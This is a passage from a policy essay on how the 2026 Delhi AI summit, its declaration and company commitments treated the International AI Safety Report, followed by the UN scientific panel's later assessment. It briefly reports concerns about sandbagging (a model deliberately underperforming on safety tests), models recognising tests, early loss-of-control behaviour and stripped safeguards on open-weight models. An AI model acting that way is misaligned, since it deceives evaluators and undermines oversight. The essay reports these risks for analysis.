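Specialists in Delhi treated the report as an agreed basis for discussion, but the leaders seem to have made little use of it. Modi, the summit's host, Macron, who co-chaired the previous summit, and Guterres, the head of the UN, all spoke at the plenary on 19 February, and none of them mentioned it. Other leaders who spoke there may have done so.

In his speech, published by PMINDIA (2026), Modi said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that "India does not see fear in AI". He also raised safety concerns, comparing AI to nuclear power and calling for labels on AI-generated content and more vigilance about children. He argued that sharing code openly lets millions of young people make it safer. The report is more cautious about open models.

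Macron spoke mainly about technological independence and investment, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) shows. His safety proposals were about children, including a French plan to ban social networks for those under 15. Both leaders thus concentrated on the visible harms that Teo had in mind, and they didn't need a scientific review to know that voters were worried about them.

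Guterres's omission of the report from *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* is more significant. He wanted to "replace hype and fear with shared evidence", which is almost exactly the report's purpose, but he expected that evidence to come from the UN's 40 experts, whose appointment he announced in the same speech. He had little reason to promote a rival to the institution he was launching.

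Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, came closest to joining the specialists when he addressed AI Safety Connect Day in person and urged "middle powers", the countries beyond the AI superpowers, to work together on shared standards. The next day he told reporters that safeguards should not be sacrificed for innovation, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Coverage of his address describes him arguing for cooperation on political grounds, with no reference to the report.

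### Press coverage and criticism

Journalists who covered the report's events mostly relayed the warnings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (2026) summarised the 20 February panel and led with the danger from agents. The Manila Times' *GenAI risks overtake safety systems* (2026) highlighted Bengio's account of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a safety test. It also covered Teo and Gobind at length, and presented smaller countries as having a role in demanding transparency. Neither article questioned the report's evidence.

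The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) was less receptive. It described the summit as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". Bengio had rejected that label two weeks earlier, telling Transformer that there was now empirical evidence for several concerns that had once been theoretical. The first edition had also met with impatience. According to AI for Good, a former Chinese ambassador to the UK suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") at the 2025 Paris summit. The second edition is also long, at 220 pages.

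Direct criticism of the report was rare in Delhi. The most serious challenge came from Indian speakers talking about evidence in general. Balaraman Ravindran, who had been India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, told the UN session that stories about children becoming dependent on AI "are coming to us from the west". He said nobody knew whether the same thing was happening in India, or whether its cities and villages differed, and that India lacked a benchmark for judging an AI assistant for farmers. He didn't mention the report, but his objection applies to parts of it. For example, its evidence on overall employment comes from Denmark and the United States, whose labour markets have little in common with India's.

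Amitabh Kant, who represented India in the G20 negotiations, told AI Safety Connect Day that if women, farmers and students don't use AI, it is "not fit for purpose". The report's figures help explain why this resonated. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A delegate from one of those regions might reasonably have seen the absence of AI as the more immediate problem.

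Soumya Swaminathan, an Indian scientist who was chief scientist of the World Health Organization during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave the UN session an example of how global advice can go wrong when it rests on evidence from rich countries. Some of the organisation's recommendations suited those countries but not poorer ones, and she thought its critics had been right. She said governments sometimes have to make policy before better evidence is available, but should then ask for the evidence they need and change course when it arrives.

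## Whether the summit's agreements took up the report's conclusions

The Delhi agreements took up very little of the report. They called for better evidence on how people use AI and on how well it works in different languages, which were two of the report's concerns. They contained almost nothing on cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

Governments and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement. It recognises the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of safety tools, benchmarks and best practices. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the summit, are two voluntary promises by AI companies.

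### What the documents contain

The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one short passage on "secure and trusted AI". The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also say it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better, but do not specify any. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the main text of the Bletchley summit, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in Delhi's.

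The declaration doesn't mention the *International AI Safety Report* either, although all eleven signatories of the Seoul statement on using the report endorsed the declaration. The omission may be less deliberate than it looks, because the declaration also doesn't name the earlier summits or the OECD's AI principles. It names only products of the summit's own working groups, such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook on workforce training.

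The Trusted AI Commons came from the working group on safe and trusted AI. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, chaired that group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, the Commons will hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). India will host a small secretariat. The Commons could help a government that has no testers of its own check an AI system before buying it.

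But in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview from June, Ravindran said that the Commons had not yet launched and had not received enough money to develop anything, so for now it would only collect other people's work. A library of existing tests can spread good practice, but it can't close the evaluation gap, because the gap comes from flaws in those tests.

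Thirteen companies signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, they promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and to improve their testing across languages and cultures. Ravindran said that two other companies, which he didn't name, declined to sign, although the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight".

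The first promise could improve the evidence on jobs. Ravindran argues that a government can't plan for changes in employment without knowing which sectors are adopting AI and for what. That's true, but data from a chatbot company will show what people ask the chatbot to do, not whether their employers then hired fewer people. The companies also decide what to publish. The second promise is the closest match to the report, which had pointed out that models perform unevenly across cultures.

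Neither promise deals with severe risks. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the commitments a retreat from those companies made in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Delhi commitments don't cancel these promises, but several Seoul signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised, and the Delhi text contains no request that they do so. On the day the companies announced the new commitments, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*.

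In the table below, "adopts" means a document accepts the report's conclusion and acts on it, and "touches" means it covers the same subject without doing so.

| Conclusion of the report | New Delhi Declaration | Trusted AI Commons | Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release don't reliably predict real-world behaviour | Touches (benchmarks, through the Commons) | Touches (shared tests and auditing tools) | Touches (tests in more languages) |
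| AI is getting better at helping attackers find and exploit software flaws | Touches ("security in AI systems") | Omits | Omits |
| Developers can't rule out that models would help novices make biological weapons | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Models show early signs of behaviour that could lead to loss of control | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards | Touches (supports open-source applications "where appropriate") | Omits | Omits |
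| The effect on jobs is uncertain, with some signs of harm to young workers | Touches (reskilling) | Omits | Adopts in part (data on use) |
| Systems work less well in less common languages and cultures | Touches ("locally relevant innovation") | Touches (tools that countries can adapt) | Adopts |

Even the entry on cyberattacks is generous to the declaration, because "security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting an AI system from attackers, while the report's main concern was attackers who use AI. The signatories mention the benefits of open models but leave out the report's warning. They didn't satisfy supporters of open models either. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future*, by advocates of freely shared technology, finds no concrete commitments on open-source AI.

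The agreements come closest to the report's conclusions in their treatment of languages, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced them. India had made inclusion a theme of the summit long before the report's second edition came out, and would probably have asked companies for better multilingual testing anyway.

### How governments settled the text

By the time Bengio presented the report in Delhi on 20 February, it was too late to change the declaration. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper sent to EU delegations on 10 February, contains a text that differs from the final one only in small corrections, such as changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity". The safety passage is identical. The paper leaves the number of countries blank, and the remaining work in Delhi seems to have been filling in that number. The Indian government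 postponed the release from Friday 20 February to Saturday to collect more signatures, according to the AFP story in Free Malaysia Today.

On 21 February the declaration had 88 endorsers, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks down as 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, and another country later brought the total on the foreign ministry's list to 92, made up of 90 countries and the two organisations. Singh and colleagues write of 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice. The Paris statement had about 60 endorsers.

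Timing alone can't explain why the negotiators left the report out, although it had been public for only a week on 10 February. Governments with a nominee on the advisory panel had been able to comment on a draft, and Vaishnaw had written a foreword. The Council's covering note describes its text as "revised", so the negotiators had already changed the declaration at least once, and they could quickly have added a clause taking note of the report.

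India may have had a political reason for not naming the report. It wanted the widest possible support, and the United States had declined to back the report, so naming it could have put the American signature at risk. This is only a guess, but it fits the effort that went into collecting signatures.

Ravindran led the summit's work on safety and knew the report well, so his own view of it may also have mattered. When his interviewer asked in June which safety document everyone should read, he chose the *International AI Safety Report*, "particularly the previous version", and said he disagreed with many things in the current one. He didn't get to explain which, and the transcript is machine-generated, but he doesn't sound like someone who would have pressed other governments to adopt the report's conclusions.

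### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. In his speech on 20 February, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted countries to achieve "AI sovereignty" by running American chips and models under their own control, and he announced new programmes to help them pay for it.

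The United States endorsed the declaration the next day. Kratsios gave no reason in his speech, but the text contained little for him to object to. It refers repeatedly to voluntary and non-binding measures, respects national sovereignty, and is mostly about getting more people to use AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary international cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new institutions.

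A simpler explanation is that signing had no downside and pleased India. On the day of the speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals, and the two governments signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". CPPR lists 22 countries that endorsed the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, including the UK, France, Japan and Brazil, and notes that the United States was not among them. (Singh and Ravindran give the same number for a guidance note by the same working group, so one of the two accounts may have confused the documents.) If the American government had become keen on voluntary cooperation, the Commons would have been easy to support.

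The United States was consistent in declining to back the report but endorsing the declaration, because the report is about the risks that Kratsios didn't want policy to focus on, and the declaration doesn't mention those risks. If American officials did object to the report, they probably did so because of its subject.

The administration was willing to have frontier AI models examined, as long as American officials did it. Brookings reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. In May, a government centre had also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment.

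### Was it a bad outcome?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that American support for it showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

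Brakel is right about the texts, but it's less clear how much was lost in practice, since companies had kept the stronger Seoul promises unevenly. Ravindran argued in the summit's defence that safety ran through all of it, and estimated that more than 60% of the events dealt with it. His estimate is weak evidence of how many events were on safety, because it also includes those on access and cross-border collaboration, and panel discussions don't commit governments to anything.

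His better argument was that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and public services in much of the Global South, and he thought that opening the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" would have been the wrong approach. Many governments seem to share his priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions when it consulted on its own AI talks. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. India's agenda was close to what governments said they wanted.

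This justifies a summit mainly about access, but not leaving out the risks, most of which have nothing to do with human extinction. A hospital that moves its records and appointments onto AI systems has more to lose from an AI-enabled cyberattack than one that still uses paper. Ravindran came close to this point in June, when he said that models' new ability to find and exploit software flaws had surprised people, and that India had to rely on other countries' frontier models to find the flaws in its own software first. Countries that import AI need access to it partly for their own safety, and a declaration could have covered both access and risks in a paragraph.

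Others saw value in so many governments signing anything at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding laws on them. The Asia Group called the declaration a rare global consensus. The United States had not signed the declaration in Paris, and a process that includes both it and China could in principle produce a stronger agreement later.

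However, the United States and China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm. It took a much weaker text to get the United States to sign again in Delhi. The two countries also wanted different things from the summit. IAPS describes the Chinese delegation as small and quiet, perhaps because of the Chinese New Year, but says it still argued for the global governance that Kratsios rejected. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told TIME's Perrigo that other countries have little leverage over either, because frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States, with some in China.

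By the summer, there was little sign that signing the same document had brought the United States and China closer. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. So far, the hope that Delhi would lead the two to cooperate has less evidence to support it than the Indian case for access.

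### The UN panel takes up the same risks

The UN was more receptive to the report's conclusions. On 1 July 2026 its scientific panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Ravindran is also a member.

Much of the *Preliminary Report* from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI matches the safety report, including the evidence dilemma and the warnings about models that recognise tests and about misuse by novices. The panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The *Preliminary Report* page on the panel's website gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities."

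The panel also covers much of what India had wanted to discuss, including languages, the environment and unequal access. It connects access with safety more directly than either the safety report or the declaration. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. The panel gives estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also gives more space to harms already happening, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce what users already believe.

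Bengio had a leading role in both reports, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But the panel's members come from every UN region and had to reach a broad consensus, so his views alone can't explain the result. Two members are American, though all serve in a personal capacity and the findings don't bind their governments.

All 193 UN member states could discuss the report at a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. At its launch, António Guterres had told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. The United States sent a White House adviser who talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. Brookings convened experts afterwards and published their remarks without names. Some saw a first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

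In Delhi, Bengio wanted scientists to set out policy options and their likely consequences. The panel hasn't done this yet. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The mandate might still allow the panel to set out options without recommending any.

The safety reports have had some influence on legislation, though. The discussion that Brookings hosted covered California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw partly on the *International AI Safety Report*. The California law dates from 2025, so it drew on the first edition. Participants also said that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. Officials drafting a law can use a list of risks without 90 other governments agreeing to it.

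### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The companies' data on AI use are due by then, which will be the first real check on the Delhi commitments. Ravindran wants the Geneva summit to keep focusing on the Global South but to provide more funding for its initiatives. The UN will hold its second dialogue in New York in May 2027, with a new annual report from the panel.

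In his chapter of the collection by Singh and colleagues, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland start talks on an international institution to audit AI models, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva jointly funded by many countries. Such an institution would address the report's criticism of testing more directly than anything agreed in Delhi. It would also be hard to set up, because developers would have to give the auditors access to their models and Bharadwaj himself sees little interest in a global watchdog among the leading AI countries.

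If Bengio's team keeps to its usual schedule, a third edition of the safety report will come out shortly before the Geneva summit. That timing was too late for Delhi, where the declaration was almost finished a week after the report appeared. For the report to influence the wording in Geneva, the team would have to publish several months earlier, or governments would have to use the drafts that their nominees review.
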